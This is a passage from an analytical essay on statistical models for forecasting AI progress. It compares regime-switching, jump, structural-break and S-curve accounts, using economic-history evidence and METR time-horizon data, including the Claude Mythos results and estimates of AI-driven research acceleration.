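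The evidence on war and credit comes from economic history. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, looked for long collapses in consumer spending across 24 countries, using data that begin between 1890 and 1914. Most of the collapses they found happened during the two world wars and the Great Depression. Others came from financial trouble in a single country, such as South Korea in the Asian financial crisis and Argentina when its government defaulted in 2002. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that a "world disaster" has a 3.7% chance of starting each year and a 62% chance of spreading to any given country, while a country has a 0.6% chance each year of entering a disaster on its own. AI developers probably share even more of their risks, since most depend on the same few chip factories and the same investors. If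 so, data from several AI companies would contain little more information about disruptions than data from one.

### How much lost progress a recovery regains

The share of the loss that a recovery makes up is

share regained = (extra recovery pace × recovery length) ÷ (shortfall × disruption length)

The extra recovery pace is how far growth in the recovery is above normal growth, and the shortfall is how far disrupted growth is below it. In the running example, a disruption of 8 quarters at 0.2 loses 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 units. The earlier figure of about 5 units left out the current quarter and allowed for disruptions that would have happened later anyway. A recovery of 4 quarters at 1.4 regains 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units, a quarter of the loss. Full recovery at that pace would take 16 quarters, twice as long as the disruption. If growth in the recovery is 1, none of the loss is regained, as in Hamilton's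 model. At 0.5, the same 4 quarters would add 2 units to the loss.

These calculations assume a recovery of average length. The three-state matrix is flawed because a recovery ends with probability 1/4 each quarter, no matter how much progress was lost in the disruption. After a disruption of 2 quarters, which loses 1.6 units, an average recovery regains everything. After a disruption of 20 quarters, which loses 16 units, it regains a tenth of the loss. In about one disruption in seven, the recovery would leave AI further ahead than if nothing had happened. In the model, this happens only because the length of a recovery doesn't depend on the length of the disruption, though a real crisis might occasionally have the same effect, for example by forcing researchers to find more efficient methods.

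Nakamura and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking how far consumption has fallen below its potential. They call this the disaster gap, and a fixed fraction of it closes each year, so a larger loss produces a faster rebound. In the AI example, suppose a sixteenth of the gap closes each quarter after a disruption. After 8 disrupted quarters the gap is 6.4, so growth starts at 1.4 and gradually returns to 1 as the gap closes. After 20 disrupted quarters, growth starts at 2. In both cases half the gap has closed after about 11 quarters. This model is more realistic but harder to calculate, because the gap depends on every state the system has been in, which Hamilton's simple filter can't handle. Nakamura and colleagues instead used a simulation method with four runs of two million draws each.

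Chang-Jin Kim, James Morley and Jeremy Piger proposed another remedy in *Nonlinearity and the Permanent Effects of Recessions* (2005). In their model, growth gets a boost that depends on how many recent quarters were in recession. If each disrupted quarter in the AI example added 0.05 to growth in each of the next eight quarters, it would eventually restore 0.4 of the 0.8 units lost in that quarter, so half the loss would be regained however long the disruption lasted. A forecaster can still use Hamilton's filter by treating every combination of current and recent states as a separate state. With two states and eight past quarters, there are 512 combinations, which a computer can handle easily. The drawback is that the boost starts during the disruption itself, which seems odd for a chip embargo, because nothing can rebound until the chips return.

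A forecaster could also keep the recovery state and make it more likely to end as the gap closes. *A Time-Varying Markov-Switching Model for Economic Growth* (2015) uses transition probabilities that change with conditions in each country, and a model of AI progress could make them depend on the remaining gap.

### Permanent losses and rebounds

Kim, Morley and Piger disagree with Hamilton about how much output a recession permanently removes. In US GDP, they found a large rebound after recessions and only a small permanent loss, but they found larger permanent losses in other countries. Hamilton's estimate of a 3% permanent loss is weak evidence against a rebound, because his model's states don't allow for one. A model of AI progress with only a normal and a disrupted state would make the same mistake of ruling out a rebound in advance. Modelers also have to choose the shape of the post-recession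 boost, and *The possible shapes of recoveries in Markov-switching models* (Bec, Bouabdallah and Ferrara, 2011) develops a more flexible version of Kim, Morley and Piger's model, with formal tests for choosing among shapes.

A chip war or a collapse in AI financing would probably resemble the disasters that Nakamura and colleagues studied more than an ordinary recession. In their estimates, a country has a 2.8% chance of entering a disaster each year and an 83.5% chance of remaining in it from one year to the next, so a disaster lasts about six years on average. Consumption falls by about 30%, and roughly half of that fall is later reversed. They did not assume in advance that the loss would be permanent or fully reversed, so the estimate of one half comes from the data. In the AI example, reversing half the loss would mean regaining 3.2 of the 6.4 lost units, which would take 8 quarters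 at a pace of 1.4.

The one-half figure is an average over very different cases. By these estimates, the Second World War permanently lowered French consumption by about 7%, while the crisis years from 1940 to 1960 lowered South Korea's by 48%. Recovery may also depend on the cause of the disruption. Nakamura and colleagues cite an earlier study of GDP in 190 countries by Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena, which found a partial recovery after civil wars and none after financial crises. If the same holds for AI, a single recovery state would average over disruptions that have little in common, and a credit crisis would need a lower recovery pace than a war.

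AI may regain less of its lost progress than consumer spending does, because it depends much more directly on research. Nakamura and colleagues' first example of what might cause a permanent loss is time that people did not spend on research and development. Temporary losses come from things like destroyed buildings, which people can rebuild. But research that one company failed to do may be easy for another to do later, and published methods survive even if the laboratory that produced them closes.

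### Growth regimes across countries

The nearest precedent for a model with several states comes from research on why some countries grow rich. Jerzmanowski (2006), in *Empirics of hills, plateaus, mountains and plains*, started from the observation that growth varies almost as much over time within a country as between countries. He estimated a Markov-switching model in which every country moves among the same four growth regimes. The table gives his estimates, as later reported in *Acceleration, Stagnation and Crisis* (Jerzmanowski, 2011), and the AI state that most resembles each regime.

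| Regime | Long-run growth (% a year) | Standard deviation of shocks (percentage points) | Nearest AI state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable growth | 2.12 | 2.11 | Normal |
| Stagnation | 0.12 | 4.56 | Stalled |
| Crisis | −1.00 | 13.16 | Disrupted |
| Miracle growth | 6.25 | 2.71 | Fast |

Average growth in the crisis regime is only about one percentage point lower than in stagnation, but the shocks are nearly three times as large, and some of them are positive. Nakamura and colleagues similarly found that the standard deviation of consumption growth during disasters is about 12% a year, several times its normal value. The AI example uses the same noise of 0.3 in every state, which is convenient but probably wrong. If disruptions are noisier, one very good quarter during a disruption is only weak evidence that it has ended.

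Jerzmanowski let the transition probabilities depend on the quality of a country's institutions, such as the rule of law. Countries with weak institutions could start to grow fast, but seldom kept it up. For AI, the chance of a disruption might also depend on outside conditions, such as how concentrated chip production is or how much AI companies have borrowed. The usual statistical test does not work for the number of regimes, so he chose four informally, starting with two and adding more as long as all of them looked distinct. *Growth Miracles and Failures in a Markov Switching Classification Model of Growth* uses the same four regimes and groups countries by how often they switch regimes.

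These studies support the idea that growth can return to earlier states, but their models have no recovery regime, so they must classify a rebound after a crisis as miracle growth, stable growth or part of the crisis. The studies also pool data from many countries, so a crisis in Chile helps to estimate the transition probabilities for Ghana, whereas AI has only one frontier to supply data.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Markov-switching estimate of AI progress. The nearest work, Roman and Bertolotti's *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), is theoretical. It presents a mathematical model in which the spread of a new technology leads to booms and busts. The model reproduces the boom and bust in trading of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), a type of digital collectible, and the paper uses it to discuss whether AI could enter another "winter", a period in which funding and interest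 fall sharply. The paper does not estimate hidden states or transition probabilities from AI data.

### What existing models assume about a pause

Some models of an AI pause assume different paces before, during and after it, with the dates fixed in advance. One investor's estimate of how a pause would affect share prices assumes that an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, slowing progress by a factor of five. This matches the disruption in the running example, which lasts 8 quarters at a pace of 0.2. After the pause, the estimate assumes that progress resumes under regulation at 75%, 50% or 30% of its unrestricted pace, depending on how strict the rules are.

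All three recovery rates are below 1, so the recovery adds to the loss. At the middle rate of 50%, AI would lose another half unit every quarter, and after a little over three years the slow recovery would account for more of the loss than the pause itself. The estimated fall in the S&P 500 index of US shares is also more sensitive to the recovery rate than to the length of the pause. It ranges from 24.5% to 30.3% across the three recovery rates, but only from 27.5% to 29.6% as the pause lengthens from one year to four. The investor concedes that the exact figures rest on fairly arbitrary assumptions.

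In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the pace after a pause. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, including during a pause. Quadrupling the compute for research doubles the pace of progress, so research capacity doubles every year. After a two-year pause, researchers would have four times the capacity they had at the start. Gan's equations imply that if the pause came at the very beginning of the period, the work would then take about 6.5 months instead of 18. AI would reach the final milestone about 12.5 months late instead of 24, regaining almost half of the lost time.

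The two models differ mainly over whether companies would keep buying chips. The investor assumes that spending on AI training would fall by 90%, though cheaper compute would encourage other uses. Gan assumes that compute growth would not slow. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI progress might not be linear* supports Gan's assumption, arguing that computing power, energy and talent keep accumulating during a plateau because many industries rely on them, so progress afterwards could be explosive. This argument was stronger when AI companies bought a small share of the most advanced chips. They now buy so many that a long pause would probably slow chip production too, making any rebound weaker than Gan's numbers imply.

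Gan's model also suggests that an agreed pause would become more likely to end the longer it lasted, whereas a Markov chain gives every disruption a fixed chance of ending. As compute grows during the pause, a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the catch-up time for the country that is behind falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Its rival then has less time to respond, so deterring a breach takes more and more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

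## The case for one-off jumps

A forecaster may not need disrupted, stalled and recovery states. Many shocks are single events: a government bans the export of a chip, a fire destroys a data centre, or a laboratory finds a better way to train models. If progress then continues at its old pace from a higher or lower level, the event was a jump, and there is no hidden state to infer.

The best score on an index like the ECI changes only when a better model comes out, so measured capability always moves in jumps. Someone who fitted a switching model to monthly scores could easily mistake the gaps between releases for stalls. Over a year or two these steps look like steady growth, and the jumps that matter to a forecast are much larger than the gain from an ordinary release.

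A forecaster who models jumps can also ignore Julian Silk's question of how anyone could show that discrete regimes exist. All they need to know about shocks is how often they arrive and how large they tend to be.

### Steady growth plus random jumps

The jump model has one equation:

yₜ = g + Jₜ + εₜ

Here g is growth in a quarter without a jump, and εₜ is the same noise as in Hamilton's model. Jₜ is the total of any jumps in quarter t, negative for setbacks and positive for breakthroughs. It is zero in most quarters. Jumps arrive independently at an average rate of λ per quarter, so a quarter has no jump with probability e^(−λ). The size of each jump is a separate random draw. Growth returns to g in the quarter after a jump. Average growth is g plus λ times the mean jump size.

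In the running example, a normal quarter is followed by a disruption with probability 1/72. Since 90% of quarters are normal, an average of 0.9/72 = 0.0125 disruptions start each quarter, or one every 20 years. Each reduces progress by an average of 6.4 normal quarters' worth. The matching jump model therefore has g = 1, λ = 0.0125 and a mean jump of −6.4 (all illustrative). Its average growth is 1 − 0.0125 × 6.4 = 0.92, the same as in the switching model. Jump sizes should vary as much as the losses from disruptions do, because using −6.4 every time would make the forecasts too narrow.

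### A jump is a state that lasts one quarter

The switching model contains a simple jump model as a special case. If p₂₂, the probability that a disruption continues, is set to zero in Hamilton's model, every disruption lasts exactly one quarter. Growth is m₂ in that quarter and m₁ in the next, which is a jump of m₂ − m₁. Giving the disrupted state extra noise makes the jumps vary in size.

Setting p₂₂ to zero doesn't quite reproduce a true jump model, because it rules out two jumps in a row. In a true jump model, a jump is equally likely in every quarter, whatever happened in the last one. A forecaster can reproduce this by setting p₂₂ equal to p₁₂, which makes φ zero. When jumps are as rare as one in 80 quarters, the difference between the two settings is negligible.

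A forecaster can therefore fit the switching model and use the estimate of p₂₂ to judge which account fits better. For US recessions, Hamilton's survey reports values of 0.74 to 0.78, far too high for jumps. But Boldin found alternative estimates for the 1989 model that effectively made it a jump model, because terrible quarters were seldom or never consecutive.

### The quarter after a shock

The accounts differ most just after a shock begins. The table compares a disruption with a jump of average size, assuming the forecaster knows that a shock has started this quarter. Both columns allow for the small chance of further shocks.

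| Illustrative example | Switching model | Jump model |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in the quarter of the shock | 0.2 | −5.4 |
| Expected growth one quarter later | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Expected growth a year later | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Expected growth two years later | 0.70 | 0.92 |

A slow quarter makes another more likely if it is part of a slow regime but not if it was a one-off jump, so the next quarter's growth figure is strong evidence about which model is right. A figure of 0.3 is about 13 times as likely under the switching model as under the jump model. A figure of 1.0 is nearly 7 times as likely under the jump model, but it doesn't rule out the switching model, in which an eighth of disruptions end after a single quarter.

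Over a long record, the same difference appears in the correlation between growth in consecutive quarters, which is 0.34 in the switching example and zero in the jump example. A record with no disruptions would show no correlation under either model.

### Damage that unfolds over years

The −5.4 in the table can't be taken literally, because the best available model doesn't get worse unless its developer withdraws it. A shock can remove at most the progress that would have happened in that quarter, which is 1 unit in the example. Upward jumps have no such limit, so the jump account suits breakthroughs much better than setbacks. Whether 6.4 units disappear in one quarter or in eight matters a lot for a forecast two years ahead, but hardly at all for one 20 years ahead.

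The loss of a chip plant is a good example of a sudden event with lasting effects. An earthquake could destroy a plant in a minute, but AI companies would go without its chips until someone rebuilt it, which might take years.

A supporter of jumps can reply that a jump may take effect gradually. Suppose a shock lowers growth by 0.8 in its first quarter and the effect then shrinks by an eighth each quarter, to 0.7, 0.61 and so on. The losses add up to 6.4, and growth rises from 0.2 to 0.30 to 0.39 and so on. That is almost exactly the average path in the switching model, because the chance that a disruption is still under way also shrinks by an eighth each quarter.

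I think this reply works for the average forecast, but it gives up much of what made jumps attractive. The forecaster now has to estimate a rate of decay, which plays the same role as persistence, and one slow quarter again predicts another. The two models still differ in the path growth takes after the shock. With a decaying jump, growth recovers smoothly and reaches about 0.53 one year after the shock. In the switching model, growth averages 0.2 until the disruption ends and 1.0 afterwards. The loss of a chip plant may fit neither path, since companies could use chips already in the pipeline for a while and feel the worst of the shortage later.

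### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and about every four months from 2024. In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scaling of AI training, suggested that the speed-up might be a one-time effect. Developers had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, until it almost matched the compute used for pretraining in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. Once the two are equal, reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing much faster than total training compute, so the extra speed should run out. Nesov argued that if the acceleration stopped soon, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

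One month of growth at the four-month doubling time equals 1.75 months at the seven-month one, so each fast month puts the time horizon another 0.75 months ahead of the old trend. The lead stays below a year only if the fast spell lasts less than 16 months. A spell that began with the preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in September 2024 would have reached 16 months in January 2026. Newsroom America gave a four-month doubling time for METR's original plot in 2026, which suggests that the fast pace lasted longer than that.

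Nesov's mechanism could still be right if something else took over as reinforcement learning became harder to scale up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now very high and may be impossible to double again. But an explanation that needs a new jump each time the last one wears off is very close to describing a fast state.

Even on Nesov's terms, a gain spread over a year or more looks like a jump only on a scale of decades. In quarterly data it would look like a fast state, with several quick quarters in a row. Unlike a fast state, however, this gain can't recur, because reinforcement learning can catch up with pretraining only once. The gain may also have come with a lasting increase in pace, since Epoch AI found both a jump and a faster trend among reasoning models.

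### Mythos: a jump, a steeper slope or both?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new line of models above its Opus line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". On AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI that also draws on internal benchmarks, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. It was about seven months ahead on an index of cybersecurity skills in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

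A single point above the trend line is equally consistent with a jump and a steeper slope. Anthropic's estimates of the new slope depended heavily on the assumed starting point. Progress sped up by an estimated factor of 1.86 if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview. A jump would produce this pattern, because dividing the same gain by a shorter time gives a steeper slope.

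There were other reasons to suspect a jump. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to human research, so the model was not yet evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

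The writer Ramez Naam doubted that the frontier had jumped at all. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Naam converted the score to Epoch AI's public scale and concluded that Claude had only gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether that analysis meant anything.

More data can distinguish a one-off jump from a steeper slope. After a pure jump, Anthropic's lead over its old trend stays at about 6 points, whereas with a steeper slope it keeps growing. The public models released by the autumn did not settle the question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it "a valid claim", based on those models alone, that there was a step at Mythos and no change of pace.

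Scores for unreleased models, published in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then ruled that out. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company for the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't fully check the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

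Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the report as evidence of a steeper slope and infers that AI now speeds up the labour of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which had stated six weeks earlier that the company's measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The two are compatible if part of the acceleration was recent or had causes other than AI. METR thought such causes had probably contributed in late 2025.

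dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, and found that the points matched quite well if the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Because researchers would need time to put a better model to use, dprkay also tried changing the slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a factor of 1.69. Both factors are lower than METR's 1.9, partly because the jump accounts for some of the gain, though the comparison periods also differ. dprkay concedes that, with so few models and such wide error bars, the whole pattern may be noise. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is evidence against explaining all of it by a burst of compute, as Todd had suggested for Mythos, but a jump could still have come from some other source.

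When models from all developers are included, METR's factor falls to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace had roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. On that view, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This would be a one-time increase in the pace of progress rather than its level, so Anthropic's models would not return to their old rate of improvement.

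The share of the Mythos gain that came from a one-off jump matters mainly for short forecasts. A jump of 5.8 points still adds only 5.8 points five years later. If the old slope was 13.6 points a year, a slope 1.63 times as steep adds about 8.6 points more each year, and the total added exceeds the jump within nine months.

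## The case for lasting breaks and smooth acceleration

A doubling of the pace, like the one nostalgebraist described, could be permanent. The usual argument is that methods accumulate. Since OpenAI released the preview of o1, other developers have learned to train reasoning models. They won't forget how, so AI research can't go back to its 2023 state the way an economy can go back into recession.

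This argument is stronger for the level of capability than for its growth rate. Capability won't fall as long as researchers keep what they know, but how fast it grows depends on what they find next. A method can stay in use for decades after people have stopped finding ways to improve it. To conclude that the old pace won't return, one also has to argue that the new method made further progress easier, for example because reasoning models can help with research.

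### A Markov chain that only moves forward

Statisticians call a lasting change in a series a change point, and economists usually call it a structural break. Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, described a series with several breaks as a hidden Markov chain whose state can only stay where it is or move up by one. With two breaks, and so three regimes, the transition matrix is:

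| Regime this quarter | Regime 1 next quarter | Regime 2 next quarter | Regime 3 next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁₁ | 1 − p₁₁ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | p₂₂ | 1 − p₂₂ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros in the lower left mean a regime can't return once it has ended. The zero in the top right means the series can't skip a regime. The 1 is there because Chib fixes the number of breaks in advance, so the last regime has to run to the end of the data.

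Fixing the number of breaks can distort their estimated dates. Koop and Potter (2004), in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*, show that it can put too much prior weight on breaks near the end of the sample. This bias is especially harmful when studying AI progress, because the dispute is about what the newest AI models mean. Koop and Potter propose letting some of the breaks fall after the last observation.

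Chib's chain looks like Hamilton's with some of the probabilities set to zero. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) instead treats Hamilton's model as the special case, in which each new regime comes from a short list of possible states. The list helps when states do recur, because it leaves fewer parameters to estimate. If they don't recur, the estimates are inconsistent, so they may not approach the true values however much data comes in.

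### Learning the current pace but not the next one

Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 1.75, equivalent to METR's change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time. With noise of 0.3 a quarter (illustrative, as before), the standard error of the current regime's estimated average pace is 0.11 after eight quarters and 0.07 after 20. But none of those quarters contains any information about the pace after the next break. In Hamilton's model, the forecaster would already know that pace fairly well from earlier periods in the same state.

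Pesaran and colleagues get around this by assuming that all regimes, past and future, are drawn from one distribution. The forecaster estimates its centre and spread from past regimes and uses them to guess the next regime's behaviour. They tried the method on US Treasury bill rates, where they found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, and then forecast the next five years. Rates fell sharply after 2000, probably because of another break. The method's typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that ignore future breaks.

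They had seven regimes to learn from, far more than AI has. If the only known paces are 1 and 1.75, the best estimate of the standard deviation between regimes is 0.53, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 17. The forecaster would have to choose the standard deviation by judgement, so any forecast beyond the next break would mostly reflect that choice.

### AI research that speeds itself up

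The pace of AI progress might also change continuously, without breaks. AI systems already help build their successors. If better systems help more, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates smoothly for as long as this continues.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. A higher ECI score means more AI labour for research, more labour means more total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI again. He asks whether the loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the supply of compute stays fixed.

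METR's assessment of Anthropic made Davidson more confident about all three stages. The first impressed him most, because research labour had risen quickly while the ECI rose by only about two years' worth of progress. The second stage could still fail if researchers have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme version of this worry, but not against a milder version that Davidson finds more plausible, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. He updated only a little on the third stage. He concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "could still go either way".

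A simple example shows why the answer is so sensitive. Suppose progress starts at one unit per quarter, and every 10 units triple the total research effort but double the effort needed for each further unit. The pace is then 1.5 times as high after 10 units and 2.25 times as high after 20. The first 10 units take 8.2 quarters, the next 10 take 5.5 and the next 10 take 3.7. If this pattern continued, progress would become infinite after about 25 quarters, so something like the supply of chips would have to limit it first. If every 10 units instead raised research effort by only half, the pace would fall to 0.75 times its starting level after the first 10, and progress would keep slowing even without an outside limit.

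According to Cotra, growth in staff and compute offset the increasing difficulty of research and kept progress steady before AI contributed much. Unless compute grows faster, sustaining a faster pace requires research labour to grow faster. Hiring can't supply that, so the boost from AI has to keep getting larger. By this reasoning, if the boost levelled off at tenfold, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace, and a fast regime would end without any loss of knowledge or chips.

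Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the feedback loop were too weak to keep it accelerating. If progress then stayed at the faster pace, the trend would have a lasting break rather than a smooth curve.

The loop may also be weaker for some parts of research. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for the choice of a research direction. If people still had to choose research directions, that could limit the whole loop, though faster coding and experiments would still help.

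### A curve that looks like two states

Suppose growth accelerates smoothly by 0.05 each quarter, from 1.0 in the first quarter to 2.15 in the twenty-fourth, with noise of 0.3 (all numbers are illustrative). A forecaster who doesn't know this fits a two-state model. The model will tend to put the early quarters in a slow state and the late ones in a fast state. If it splits them in the middle, the two states average about 1.28 and 1.88.

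This fits quite well. Assuming a single constant pace would leave unexplained noise of 0.46 a quarter, and the two states bring it down to 0.35, close to the true 0.3. A forecaster who compared the two-state model only with constant growth would probably conclude that AI progress switches between regimes. The forecasts would then be much too low:

| Forecast (illustrative) | Expected progress over the next 8 quarters |
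|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration continues | 19.0 |
| Fast state that never ends | 15.0 |
| Fast and slow states that each last 12 quarters on average | 13.8 |

The last forecast is the worst because it predicts a return to a slow pace that was never a distinct state. More data wouldn't fix this, because the average of the supposed fast state would keep rising as new quarters came in, and the forecaster would eventually need a third, even faster state.

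If the states are real, growth should be flat within each one, so a trend inside a state would be a sign of the mistake. In the example, growth in the last four quarters of the "fast" state is on average 0.4 faster than in its first four, with a standard error of 0.21. Even this fairly strong acceleration would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Data on actual time horizons are consistent with both a lasting break and smooth acceleration. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Progress was therefore 1.14 times as fast as the historical pace in 2024 and 1.56 times as fast in 2025. It could have accelerated smoothly or switched to a faster state partway through 2024. When METR (2026) re-estimated the newer models' time horizons with more tasks, the doubling time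 over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. We would expect a poorer fit if the trend had bent, whether sharply or gradually.

Adding together series that each grow at a steady rate can also produce acceleration. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing steadily at 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's at 10-fold. The total sped up because Anthropic's share of it was rising. A two-state model fitted to the total would show a change of regime even though neither company's growth rate had changed. The frontier of AI capability could behave similarly if a company with a steeper trend overtook the others.

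### S-curves

The opposite view of smooth progress is that it speeds up and then levels off, as growth often does when a technology matures. A sigmoid, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint (the inflection) and then flattens below a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, so by this estimate the curve was already past its steepest point when the paper was published in February 2026.

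METR had rejected S-curves, saying that growth showed no sign of slowing. On its time horizons page, it also warns that the left side of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues reply that the data alone can't rule out either view. They present their curve as an alternative to take seriously and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible.

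The fit by Ge and colleagues depends heavily on how they measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a late one. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, so the early models barely affect the fit. A curve that puts GPT-4's 4-minute horizon ten times too low is off by 3.6 minutes. A curve that misses GPT-5's horizon by 10% is off by nearly 14 minutes, which counts about 14 times as much after squaring. Their S-curve has a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential has one of 340, but only the S-curve was fitted to minimize that error. Ge and colleagues call such comparisons unfair in their paper.

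On a log scale, an S-curve slows down long before its inflection, where its growth rate is half of what it was at the start. By ryan_greenblatt's figures, however, the time horizon grew about one and a half times as fast in 2025 as it had historically. The S-curve fits the last few models quite well when their time horizons are measured in hours, but it implies that growth slowed when it actually sped up.

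Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two components:

time horizon = a × base × (1 + b × reasoning)

Here "base" capability is what a model can do without reasoning. Base capability and reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability, ten weeks after the preview of o1, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning arrived just as gains in base capability were starting to slow, and the two together looked like one exponential.

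They prove a more general result for capability that is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections. With k components, growth on a log scale starts at k times the rate of a single component, then steps down towards zero as each component levels off. In this simplified version, growth can only slow unless a new component appears. A forecaster who fitted Chib's model to the resulting capability curve might find a series of lasting breaks, each to a slower pace.

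### What METR has measured since

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Ge and colleagues estimated an inflection two months before the release of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so their single curve should level off at no more than about five hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned about measurements above 16 hours, so the model's measured horizon was presumably around 16 hours or more, over three times that ceiling.

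Measurement problems don't seem large enough to explain the departure from the curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if METR had overstated the Mythos figure by that much and the GPT-5 figure not at all, Mythos's horizon would still be about 7 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR had also expanded its task suite in the meantime, raising the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This makes the old and new figures less comparable but the long horizons more trustworthy.

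The two-component model has been tested less, because its forecast stays close to METR's original trend until about 3 July 2026. Extending a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives roughly 7 hours for that date. Mythos Preview had apparently passed this months earlier, so both forecasts were too low. The model also implies that the time horizon can grow less than fourfold after the reasoning inflection, since reasoning is then halfway to its ceiling and base capability more than halfway. At a doubling time of four months, the time horizon would reach that limit by February 2027. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, which is already hard to reconcile with base capability levelling off from 2024.

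Some evidence from outside the benchmarks suggests a slowdown. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolations of METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish an inflection, but progress on messy work may follow a different curve from progress on tasks that a computer can check.

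Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model the history of AI as the sum of three S-curves, one for each wave since the 1950s. They fit this sum to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems. They estimate that the current wave grows fastest in about 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A second dataset, the number of AI papers, gives similar dates. Neither dataset measures capability, and a system that proved a famous theorem would count no more than a minor one.

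The three waves have estimated peak rates of about 1.7, 2.2 and 96 new systems a year. Each has a fast phase followed by a slow one, which resembles a pattern of recurring states. But the third peak was more than 40 times as fast as either earlier one, so the first two waves would have been no help in predicting its pace.

### If the old pace came back

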